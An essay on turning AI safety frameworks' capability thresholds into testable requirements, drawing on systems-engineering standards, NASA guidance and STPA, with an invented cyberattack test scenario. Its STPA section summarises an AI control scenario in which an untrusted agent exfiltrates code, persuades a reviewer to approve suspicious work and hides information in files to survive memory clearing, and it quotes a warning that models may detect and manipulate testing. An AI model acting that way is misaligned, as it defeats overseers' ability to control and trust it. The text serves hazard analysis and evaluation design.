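# Testable Requirements and Verification in Systems Engineering as a Model for AI Threat Models

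## What requirements, verification and AI threat models are

Systems engineering is the discipline of getting complicated products, such as spacecraft, railways and hospital equipment, to do what people want them to do. Engineers write down each thing the product has to do as a single sentence, called a requirement. For each requirement, they decide how someone will check it and which result will count as a pass. This checking is called verification.

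AI companies have a related writing problem. Since 2023, a number of them have published safety frameworks, which describe what capabilities would lead the company to treat an AI model as dangerous and what it would do then. Someone has to turn these often vague descriptions into tests. A tester who knows only that a model might help a novice attacker "significantly" cannot work out whom to recruit, what to measure or what score should cause alarm. Engineers have long experience of fixing such sentences, but their methods carry over only partly to AI because a danger threshold is a different kind of statement from the ones they mostly verify.

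### Where the engineering rules come from

The international standard for requirements is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, which the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publish jointly. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018), the current edition, replaced the first edition (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2011). It sets out the steps by which a project arrives at its requirements and the contents of the resulting documents, for hardware, software and services of any size. ISO/IEC/IEEE confirmed the 2018 text after a review that ended in April 2025, but is preparing a third edition. Comments on the draft closed on 16 April 2026.

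The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society, lists 15 characteristics of good needs and requirements and 42 rules for wording them in its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023). *INCOSE Needs and Requirements Manual* (Wheatcraft, Ryan and Katz, 2025) covers how to manage needs and requirements over a product's whole life. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* is a working manual. It is most useful here on checking, because it explains how to prepare a test, run it, and handle an unexpected result.

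### Needs, requirements, constraints and conditions

An electric kettle can illustrate the vocabulary. A household has two needs: to make tea without a long wait, and to keep the kettle from boiling dry when somebody forgets about it. ISO/IEC/IEEE do not include a separate entry for "need" in their list of terms, but INCOSE distinguishes a need statement, which is an "agreed-to expectation", from a requirement statement, which is an "agreed-to obligation" that somebody or something must produce a result.

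In the standard's definition, a requirement is a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". For the kettle, an engineer might write two:

- The kettle shall heat one litre of water from 15 °C to boiling within four minutes.
- When the water boils, the kettle shall switch off its heating element within ten seconds.

A constraint is a limit that comes from outside the design. A household wall socket delivers only so much current, for example, and the kettle's designer has to work within that limit.

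A condition is a measurable attribute that marks the circumstance or event under which a requirement applies. In the second sentence, the condition is "when the water boils". The requirement does not apply until then, so a kettle that sits cold all day has not violated it. Boiling starts the ten seconds and does not itself count as a success or a failure.

ISO/IEC/IEEE allow a "measurable" condition to be qualitative, and they define an attribute as a characteristic that people or machines can distinguish. Steam at a kettle's spout would probably count, as long as two people watching the kettle would agree about when it appeared.

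### Four checks with two names

Engineers apply the words "verify" and "validate" both to the written requirement and to the finished product, which makes four checks in all.

| Check | What the engineer examines | How the kettle project could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a requirement | Whether the sentence is well formed | The draft reads "shall boil water quickly" |
| Validating a requirement | Whether the sentence asks for what people want | The household makes one cup at a time and minds the noise more than the wait |
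| Verifying a system | Whether the finished kettle does what the sentence demands | A litre takes five minutes on the test bench |
| Validating a system | Whether the finished kettle serves its purpose in real use | A litre boils in time, but the full kettle is too heavy for the person who makes the tea |

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines the two checks on requirements, and NASA defines the two checks on products. The product checks can look alike, since both may consist of running the product and observing it, but NASA distinguishes them by the test conditions and by what the product is compared with. In verification testing, engineers or technicians use instruments in a controlled environment and compare the results with the approved requirements. In validation testing, they put the product in realistic conditions, with typical users in mind, and compare it with the customer's intended use. A project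 may combine the two tests to save money.

A product can pass verification and still fail validation, as the heavy kettle does, because verification checks only whether the product meets its written requirements. Similarly, an AI test can match a threshold's wording exactly and still miss the harm that people had in mind.

### Threat models, capability thresholds and dangerous capability evaluations

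Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first AI safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. METR, a research organisation that helped to invent the format, published the fullest comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

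A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, how, under what conditions, and with what result. METR finds that the three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

A company uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. Of the frameworks METR quotes, Google DeepMind's describes this step most plainly. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then set the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. OpenAI works in the same order, and an internal safety group approves its threat models. An engineer would recognise the procedure, because it turns a fear into a written threshold much as the kettle project turned a wish into a written requirement.

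The sentences vary a great deal. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Meta defines its high and moderate levels by uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

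A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful or help someone do it. One threat model may require several of these evaluations. METR reports that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

### The threshold as a condition

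It is tempting to read a capability threshold as a requirement on the model, along the lines of "the model shall not be able to help a novice build a weapon", and to read the evaluation as the verification of that requirement. Most frameworks do not work that way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a level called High, and the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Put into the kettle's form, the rule is:

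*When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI shall withhold it from deployment until the safeguards are sufficient.*

The threshold is the condition, as "when the water boils" was, and the company is the party with the obligation. This is consistent with engineering practice, since INCOSE counts organisations among the things to which a requirement can apply. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the same structure. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the matching safeguards were in place.

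The evaluation, like the kettle's thermostat, detects whether the event has happened. A model crossing the threshold is not itself a failure, but the company fails if it then does not act. To check whether the company kept its word, an outsider first has to establish whether the model crossed the threshold, just as checking that a kettle switched off in time requires knowing when the water boiled.

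This is why the word "measurable" in the standard's definition matters so much for AI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, also requires signatories to define risk tiers that "are measurable". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they stay flexible while the science is young. The engineering definition permits qualitative thresholds if different assessors would reach the same answer about the same model. It is hard to be confident that they would when a threshold uses a phrase like Microsoft's "meaningful uplift".

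Anthropic uses more numbers in one threshold, the one for automated AI research. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the company's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), so a doubled rate means two such years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Two assessors could still disagree about what counts as "plausibly", but they would be arguing about the same quantity.

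Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It asks developers for strong arguments for safety, and concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. By the engineering definition, a condition is unfinished if nobody yet knows how to measure it.

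The mapping has limits. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks but none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so the mapping does not apply to those three. The obligation can also be softer than "shall". Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. A framework can also have more than one trigger for the same danger. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches this level receives proportionate assessment and mitigation before it reaches a critical level. These differences change what a company must do and when, but any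 threshold still has to be measurable.

### The reversed direction of proof

NASA describes verification as proof that a product "can meet each 'shall' statement". The engineer hopes that it can, which is comparatively easy to show. If a kettle boils a litre in three and a half minutes on the bench, it can boil a litre within four, though showing that it will do so every morning for ten years takes more testing. For some requirements, NASA accepts a single demonstration by a highly qualified test pilot at the limits of an aircraft's performance.

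People who run dangerous capability evaluations often hope the model will fail. A model that succeeds on a task that fairly represents the threshold has the capability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given unclear instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared therefore include commitments on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do so that the test does not underestimate it. Kettle engineers have little need for elicitation because the manufacturer already wants the kettle to perform at its best.

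The incentives are also reversed. When a test result differs from the expected one, NASA tells its engineers to stop and find out whether the product or the test procedure is at fault. A manufacturer whose kettle fails a test will do this without being told. A developer whose model fails at a dangerous task has the result it hoped for, so it has much less reason to check whether the procedure was broken.

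Engineers sometimes have to prove a negative, such as that a kettle will not shock its user. They usually do this by measuring a related quantity, such as the current that leaks to the casing, and they understand the physics well enough to trust the result between the points they tested. No comparable theory predicts a language model's abilities on untested tasks from its results on tested ones. Unlike kettles, AI systems also "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", Anthropic warns.

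Companies cannot avoid such negative claims by moving their thresholds. The EU Code requires each signatory to have at least one risk tier that its model has not reached, so each signatory is always claiming that its model cannot yet do something. The number of failed attempts needed to support such a claim is a statistical question.

A result can also be undecided, as in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical, the level above High. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this, but it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored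 every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

As METR quotes it, the framework requires safeguards when a model "reaches" Critical. OpenAI followed a broader rule in August: the company shall apply the safeguards unless it can show that a model is below Critical. The two rules give the same result for a model that has clearly shown the ability or clearly lacks it, but they differ when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Astra in August.

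## From a general worry to a bounded scenario

A fear such as "AI could help criminals" leaves open which criminals, what crime and how much help. Engineering projects often begin with wishes just as vague, and the process that ISO/IEC/IEEE set out for them starts well before anyone writes a requirement. The project team identifies who has a stake in the product and collects their concerns. It then describes how people will use the product, works through specific episodes of use, and records the limits and assumptions that come up. A threat modeler can follow the same process, but for a use that the product's maker wants to prevent.

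### Stakeholders and their concerns

A stakeholder is any person or organisation with "a right, share, claim or interest" in a system. The ISO/IEC/IEEE examples include users, developers, regulators and the people who dispose of the product at the end of its life. By this definition, if criminals use an AI model to help them attack a firm, the firm's owner could reasonably count as a stakeholder in the model.

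Engineers call the process of collecting concerns "requirements elicitation". Here, "elicitation" means finding out what people want, not what a model can do. The standard's definition covers only the needs of customers and end users, whom the team might survey or show a prototype. That is enough for a kettle, since the buyer and the person it might scald usually live in the same household. In AI misuse, the end user is the attacker, and the definition can leave out the victim, who may never have used the model.

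*Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* defines a goal as the perceived need of a "legitimate stakeholder", which excludes the attacker's wishes. Threat modellers still have to know what an attacker wants and can do, but they can hardly ask attackers directly, so they ask people who study attackers or defend against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers survey experts, bring AI researchers together with specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and run tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an imagined incident.

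Some analysts start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could contribute. Others start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two, which seems right because analysts who start only from known catastrophes will overlook new ones, while starting only from abilities may produce a long list of skills that isn't linked to any particular harm.

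### Building the running example

The next document is the operational concept, which describes in broad terms how an organisation expects people to use a system, from the point of view of its users and operators. According to NASA's *Software Requirements Analysis*, work on software requirements starts with a good understanding of this concept. As part of it, engineers write operational scenarios, which are imagined sequences of events in which the product interacts with its users and surroundings. Engineers use these scenarios first to judge the requirements and later to verify and validate the finished system.

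For a dangerous capability evaluation, the fullest checklist of what such a scenario needs is in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. An evaluator should specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. Here is an invented scenario of that kind, which will serve as the running example:

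*One person with no security training, 1,000 dollars and four weeks tries to halt a simulated 50-employee firm's network for a working day, with the AI model or with only a search engine.*

| Engineering step | Question about the harm | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify stakeholders | Who is harmed? | A firm with 50 employees |
| Collect their concerns | What outcome do they fear? | Nobody can use the network for a working day |
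| Write the operational concept | Who acts, and with what skill? | One person with no security training |
| Write an operational scenario | Along what path? | Getting into the network, then halting it |
| Record constraints | With what resources? | 1,000 dollars and four weeks |
| Record assumptions | What is taken as true without a check? | The simulated firm resembles a real one |
| No counterpart | What could the person do anyway? | Whatever a search engine allows |

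The actor's skill comes first because it determines whom the tester recruits. Professional security testers might halt the network with or without the model, and their success would not show what novices could do. CSIS pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a harm becomes feasible. Each actor starts with some rungs already in place, such as expertise, money or access, and a model adds more. The same model can therefore leave a novice no closer to the gate in practice while giving a well-equipped laboratory the last rung it lacked.

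Limits on money and time keep the person from making up for a lack of skill, since they could hire an expert with 100,000 dollars or become one in three years. These limits are constraints in the engineering sense, except that they apply to the attacker rather than the designer. They also determine much of the study's cost, because somebody has to supervise each participant for four weeks.

Two biology studies that CSIS describe show how much the outcome matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the work in a real laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to how many completed the several stages. Only the first study would support a threat model about "helping novices with biology". In the running example,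 the working day also fixes the outcome. Without it, a participant who knocked one printer offline for five minutes could claim success.

The path shows where the model might help and where it cannot. Two stages are enough for now, though a tester will have to split them further.

The last row of the table has no counterpart because a kettle's designer never asks how fast the household could boil water without a kettle. Safety frameworks do include this kind of comparison. The Frontier Model Forum reserves these frameworks for risks where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools", and gives search engines as an example. Choosing the comparison condition is hard. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so a tester has to decide whether to switch those off. A real attacker without this model could also use another company's model if it were just as good.

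The Forum describes a related dilemma over how to set acceptable risk. A standard fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. Comparing each model with the tools available today keeps the standard current, but it permits "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk and the total keeps rising. The search engine in the running example is closer to the fixed standard.

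Each boundary also excludes some cases. This scenario does not cover a gang of five, a hospital or an attacker who already works at the firm, so engineers write several scenarios.

### Where safety-related errors begin

Software errors on two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, are evidence that early omissions are dangerous. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors that engineers found when they put the parts together and tested the whole. She counted 87 safety-related errors (those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects) on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had put it there, and what weakness in the project had made the mistake likely.

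In the largest group of errors, 52% of Voyager's and 47% of Galileo's, the software behaved differently from what its functional requirements specified. Lutz traced most of these errors to people failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those safety-related cases a requirement was missing altogether. When two parts of a spacecraft interacted wrongly, the usual cause was poor communication between teams rather than within one. Of the errors in a condition or limit, 73% were safety-related, which makes them especially relevant to anyone who writes capability thresholds. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often originate in design.

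These are old figures from two spacecraft, and the engineers caught the errors before launch. The log also could not include missing requirements that nobody noticed, so the true share of omissions may have been higher. Later work had similar findings. NASA (2013) described a review in which engineers traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of requirements, functions or interfaces rather than to coding. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024) reports an analysis by Prokop of failures in 31 spaceflight systems and 24 from other industries. In 40% of cases the software had no code for the situation it met, often because nobody had written the requirement, and only 18% were conventional programming mistakes. The 2024 review advises caution with all such counts, because investigators often do not record why they blamed software for an accident.

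Nobody has made a comparable count for AI evaluations. If the pattern carries over, the most serious mistake in a threat model will be omitting a scenario, because there will be no test for it. Careful work at the start reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), argued that teams on complicated projects keep discovering requirements after the product is in use.

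### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Lutz recommended identifying hazards early, while the team is still analysing requirements. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its standard guide. STPA is based on the premise that harm results from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. A teaching example from Thomas (2024), about a spacecraft lander, shows how STPA's four steps fit together.

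1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts list the losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders cannot accept, such as a crash. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One would be that the lander's thrusters are off while it is still descending. Turned round, the hazard becomes a constraint: the thrusters must not be off during descent.
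2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The lander's computer commands the thrusters and receives a signal when the legs touch the ground.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four cases: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. On the lander, the dangerous case is a command to disable the thrusters in mid-air.
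4. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why that could happen. As the legs unfold they vibrate, the vibration produces a touchdown signal, and the computer shuts the thrusters down.

INCOSE teaching material describes a real case in which a spacecraft's descent engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Checking each component for faults might never have revealed the problem, because the danger came from how the legs, the signal and the software interacted.

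The method would also improve the running example. The loss is a day's work, and the hazard is that an outsider can switch off machines the staff need. One controller is the firm's network administrator, who can disconnect a compromised computer. Going through the four cases, an analyst reaches "too late" and asks why the administrator might be slow. Perhaps the alerts arrive at night and nobody reads them until morning. The scenario assumed only that the simulated firm "resembles a real one", but the administrator's working hours could easily affect the results as much as the AI model does. So the assumption should also specify, for instance, that the firm has one part-time administrator who works office hours.

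### STPA on an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a scenario from an earlier paper on AI control, the practice of limiting what an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, and the agent might send the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius listed six losses and took 18 hazards from a threat model he assumed the company already had. He then traced one loss, the theft of intellectual property, through one hazard, the agent transmitting sensitive data.

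From the resulting unsafe control actions he picked four and wrote a loss scenario for each:

- The security team notices an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist.
- A command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody has a way to confirm that it worked.
- The agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work.
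- The agent stores information in ordinary files and so gets around the clearing of its memory.

Testing the model alone would not reveal the first two problems, which lie in the company's management and its software. The third could be turned quite directly into a dangerous capability evaluation that tests whether the model can persuade a trained reviewer to approve work the reviewer would otherwise reject. Mylius argues more generally that when a loss scenario depends on a model's ability, it shows where a company needs a threshold.

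The exercise is at best suggestive evidence for STPA. Mylius analysed a described system rather than a real one, covered only the period after deployment, and gave no likelihoods. He found causes that the earlier paper had not spelled out, but that paper was never meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. His best evidence that STPA is useful in practice comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used it to find defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but the project concerned the reliability of Google's services, not misuse of AI. Mylius also took the original worry from an existing threat model, not from STPA, so his analysis would probably have missed any harm that model omitted.

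### Speaking for people who are not customers

All six losses on Mylius's list belong to the AI company: its intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and ability to operate. He acknowledges that a full analysis could add other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security. The choice of losses affects the rest of the analysis because analysts trace each hazard back to a loss. If someone used code stolen from the AI company to halt the 50-employee firm's operations, analysts would count a lawsuit or bad publicity for the AI company but not the firm's own losses.

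Governments are the most obvious stand-in for people no one has consulted. Regulators already count as stakeholders under the standard, and some governments have written down what they consider a catastrophe. The UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. AI companies' frameworks focus on harms of a similar size. The harm in the running example is far smaller. If each employee's lost day costs 300 dollars (another invented figure), the firm loses 15,000 dollars, and it would take about 670,000 such attacks to reach 10 billion dollars. The firm's owner could reasonably regard the AI company as answerable to her, but a framework written for catastrophes would not cover her concern unless the attacks were very numerous.

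Outside experts are the other usual stand-in. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers regularly consult academics, officials and people in industry, but concedes that decisions about acceptable risk need "inclusive public discourse". Experts can estimate how an attack would unfold, but they have no special knowledge of how much a given outcome would hurt. A threat modeller could ask people who resemble the victims about that. Owners of small firms know whether a day without a network is a nuisance or a threat to the business, and whether the running example should have specified an hour or a week instead.

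## Wording the statement of harm so that it can be tested

The scenario of the novice and the 50-employee firm still has to become a sentence that a tester can work from. Engineers build such sentences from a set of five parts. The kettle's second requirement has all five: "When the water boils, the kettle shall switch off its heating element within ten seconds."

| Part | In the kettle's requirement | Question for a statement of harm |
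|---|---|---|
| Condition | When the water boils | In what circumstances? |
| Subject | the kettle | Who acts? |
| Action | shall switch off | What do they do? |
| Object | its heating element | To what or whom? |
| Measured value | within ten seconds | How much, how often or how fast? |

INCOSE calls a template like this a pattern and its parts slots. The main benefit of a pattern is that writers notice when a slot is empty. "AI could help criminals" has a subject and an action but no condition or measured value, so nobody can test it.

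The choice of verb matters too. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in the agency's handbook, uses "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts or declarations of purpose, and "should" for goals. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "we will" for the company's own plans and "should" for its recommendations to the industry. The table therefore contains purposes and goals but no requirements under NASA's convention, which Anthropic never promised to follow.

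### Characteristics of a good requirement

INCOSE lists nine characteristics for a single requirement: necessary, appropriate to its level, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, and conforming to an agreed pattern. Another six apply to a whole set of requirements, including completeness and consistency.

A requirement is unambiguous if "all intended audiences" can interpret it in only one way. The audiences for a capability threshold include the company's testers, outside reviewers and, increasingly, regulators, so a phrase that everyone in the company understands may still be ambiguous. A requirement is singular if it states one thing. When a threshold names several weapons or kinds of attacker, a model can meet it for one and not for another, and the testers then have to decide the overall result.

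INCOSE's definition of "verifiable" is less strict than it sounds, because it requires only that somebody can check the requirement "to the approving authority's satisfaction". For a kettle, that authority might be a retailer or a safety inspector. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve the company's risk reports. Wording precise enough for those two people may be too loose for an outsider who has to decide whether to believe them.

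### INCOSE's wording rules

Six of INCOSE's 42 rules matter most for statements of harm. The kettle sentences here are illustrations.

| Rule | INCOSE's advice | A sentence that breaks it | A repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Avoid "some", "about", "significant", "sufficient", "adequate" | The kettle shall hold a reasonable amount of water | The kettle shall hold one litre of water |
| Escape clauses | Avoid "where possible", "if necessary", "as appropriate" | The kettle shall switch off at boiling where possible | Delete "where possible" |
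| Open-ended clauses | Avoid "including but not limited to", "etc." | The kettle shall fit sockets in France, Spain, etc. | Name every country |
| Explicit conditions | State when the requirement applies | The kettle shall switch off within ten seconds | Add "When the water boils" |
| Ranges of values | Give each quantity an acceptable range | The lid shall be 120 mm wide | The lid shall be 119 to 121 mm wide |
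| Measurable performance | Give a specific target | The kettle shall boil water quickly | The kettle shall boil one litre within four minutes |

Escape clauses weaken a requirement the most, because the manufacturer can always use one to excuse a failure. If the kettle does not switch off, the manufacturer can reply that switching off was not possible. The rule on ranges also matters, because no lid is exactly 120 mm wide, and without a stated range the inspector has to make one up during the inspection.

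Some rules for writing requirements don't transfer to AI threat models, such as INCOSE's advice to cut phrases like "to be able to". INCOSE cuts them because "the kettle shall boil water" is a stronger requirement than "the kettle shall be able to boil water". But a capability threshold needs the phrase, because a model that could help an attacker crosses the threshold even if it has never done so.

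### NASA's list of unverifiable words

One item on NASA's checklist is whether a requirement is free of words that nobody can verify. Examples include "flexible", "easy", "fast", "robust", "adequate", "sufficient", "safe" and words ending in "ly".

The space agency objects to the word "safe" in a requirement because it does not identify the harm to be prevented. An engineer who writes that a kettle shall be safe has not yet worked out what would hurt the person using it. Once she has, she can set a limit on the current that leaks to the casing, and a technician can measure it. The word "safe" belongs in the statement of need, which is written before this work is done.

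"Sufficient" is on both NASA's and INCOSE's lists of terms to avoid in requirements. OpenAI's rule for its High level relies on the same term, since the company withholds a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A precise threshold would make it possible to measure whether a model has reached High, but the rule also needs a way to measure whether the safeguards are good enough.

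Writers often use vague words because they don't yet know the number. NASA advises them to give a best estimate, mark it "To Be Resolved", and record the reason for the estimate, what would settle the figure, who is responsible for settling it, and the deadline.

### Experiments on wording

Researchers have run an experiment on at least one of these rules, the one on active voice. Femmer and colleagues gave 15 university students seven one-sentence requirements each. One group read them in the active voice, and the other read sentences of similar meaning in the passive. The students turned each sentence into a domain model, which is a diagram of the people and things involved and the links between them, for a total of 105 diagrams.

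*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) found that passive sentences affected the number of links missing from the diagrams, but made no statistically significant difference to the number of missing actors or objects. The result for actors is surprising, because a passive sentence such as "the heating element shall be switched off" lets the writer leave out who or what switches it off. With only 15 students, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The 105 diagrams are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each student drew seven, and those seven probably have a lot in common.

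The 2024 paper reanalysed the data with Bayesian statistics, partly because the original tests had considered passive voice in isolation. Frattini and colleagues also ran a follow-up study with a revised hypothesis. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) counts three studies of passive voice and domain models. Together, they suggest that passive voice makes the models slightly less complete.

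This is enough to justify using the active voice as an easy precaution, but it is only weak evidence about AI thresholds. Drawing a diagram from one sentence is much simpler than designing a four-week study, and the problems with thresholds come mostly from words like "significantly", which the passive-voice comparison did not address. A more useful experiment would be to give the same threshold to ten evaluation teams working separately and compare whom they would recruit, what they would measure and what score would alarm them.

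### The running example, badly and well

A first attempt at the statement of harm for the invented scenario might read:

*With the model's help, a small company's network could be significantly disrupted.*

The sentence is in the passive voice and doesn't identify the attacker, so one tester might recruit schoolchildren and another professional hackers. "Significantly disrupted" could describe a slow printer or a dead network. A "small" company might have five employees or 200. Because of "could", a single success in a thousand attempts would make the sentence true. The word "help" doesn't specify what the tester should compare the model with.

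Here is a better version, still invented:

*When participants work alone for four weeks with 1,000 dollars each, at least 30% of those with the AI model halt the simulated firm's network for one working day, compared with 10% of those with only a search engine.*

All five parts are now there. The condition is the time and the money, the subject is the participants with the model, and the measured values are the two percentages and the working day. The whole sentence can then serve as the condition in a rule about what the developer shall do. INCOSE also asks writers to define their terms in a glossary, which keeps the sentence readable:

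- *Participant*: an adult who has never studied computer security or worked in it.
- *Simulated firm*: a copy of a 50-employee firm's network, with one part-time administrator who works office hours.
- *Halt*: none of the 50 employees can open a shared file or send a message.
- *Working day*: eight hours in a row, starting at 9 a.m.
- *Search engine*: one that shows no AI-written answers.

The precise wording has its own defects. A participant who halts the network for seven hours now counts as a failure, although the firm's owner would still consider that harmful. The 10% is also a prediction about the search-engine group. If 25% of that group succeeded, a result of 30% with the model would be much less alarming, but the statement doesn't cover that case. But the testers can see these defects and argue about them before the study starts. With the first version, they would probably argue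 afterwards, when everyone knew which answer suited them.

### Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons

Anthropic's thresholds are useful to audit because the company has published several versions within a year. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

The threshold for known types of weapon covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Most of these words would not survive an engineering review:

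- "Significantly" breaks both lists. INCOSE names "significant" as a vague adjective, and NASA's objection to "ly" words covers the adverb.
- "Help" has no comparison condition. A model might help a great deal compared with a library and hardly at all compared with last year's model.
- "Individuals or groups", "create/obtain" and "chemical and/or biological" each offer a choice. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different cases, even without counting people who want both kinds of weapon, and a model could be dangerous in one and useless in the other seven.
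- "Basic technical backgrounds" is the most testable phrase, because Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A tester could recruit on that basis, though a biologist and a civil engineer would start from very different places.
- "Catastrophic" has an uncertain meaning. Anthropic explains "catastrophic risk" in general as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. In the threshold for novel weapons, it uses a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19. Nothing in the threshold for known weapons tells the reader which scale applies.

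There is also no limit on money or time, and no success rate.

Anthropic has kept this wording since February, perhaps because little depends on it at present. The company already treats its models as having crossed the threshold, applies the matching safeguards, and plans to maintain or improve them, so nobody needs to work out exactly where the threshold is. The wording would matter much more if Anthropic wanted to remove the safeguards from a weaker model, or if another developer adopted the sentence.

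### The version 3.3 rewrite of the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new types of weapon in version 3.3 of its policy, on 26 May 2026. The old text, found in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), closely resembles the threshold for known weapons. The new text is still in version 3.4, and much of its extra detail is in footnotes.

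| Element | Before version 3.3 | Since version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model adds | It can "significantly help" | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
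| How scarce the expertise is | Not stated | The team would otherwise have to recruit one of "a small number" of leading specialists, for example hundreds |
| Comparison condition | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Task | "create/obtain and deploy" | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" |
| Scale of harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

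The new text is much easier to test against. A tester knows roughly whom to recruit and can give a second team a model from 2023. The fixed year also prevents the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, because the comparison does not become more lenient each time somebody releases a better model. Because the text says "substitute for" a specialist, the judges can decide whether the team got as far as it would have with one on staff.

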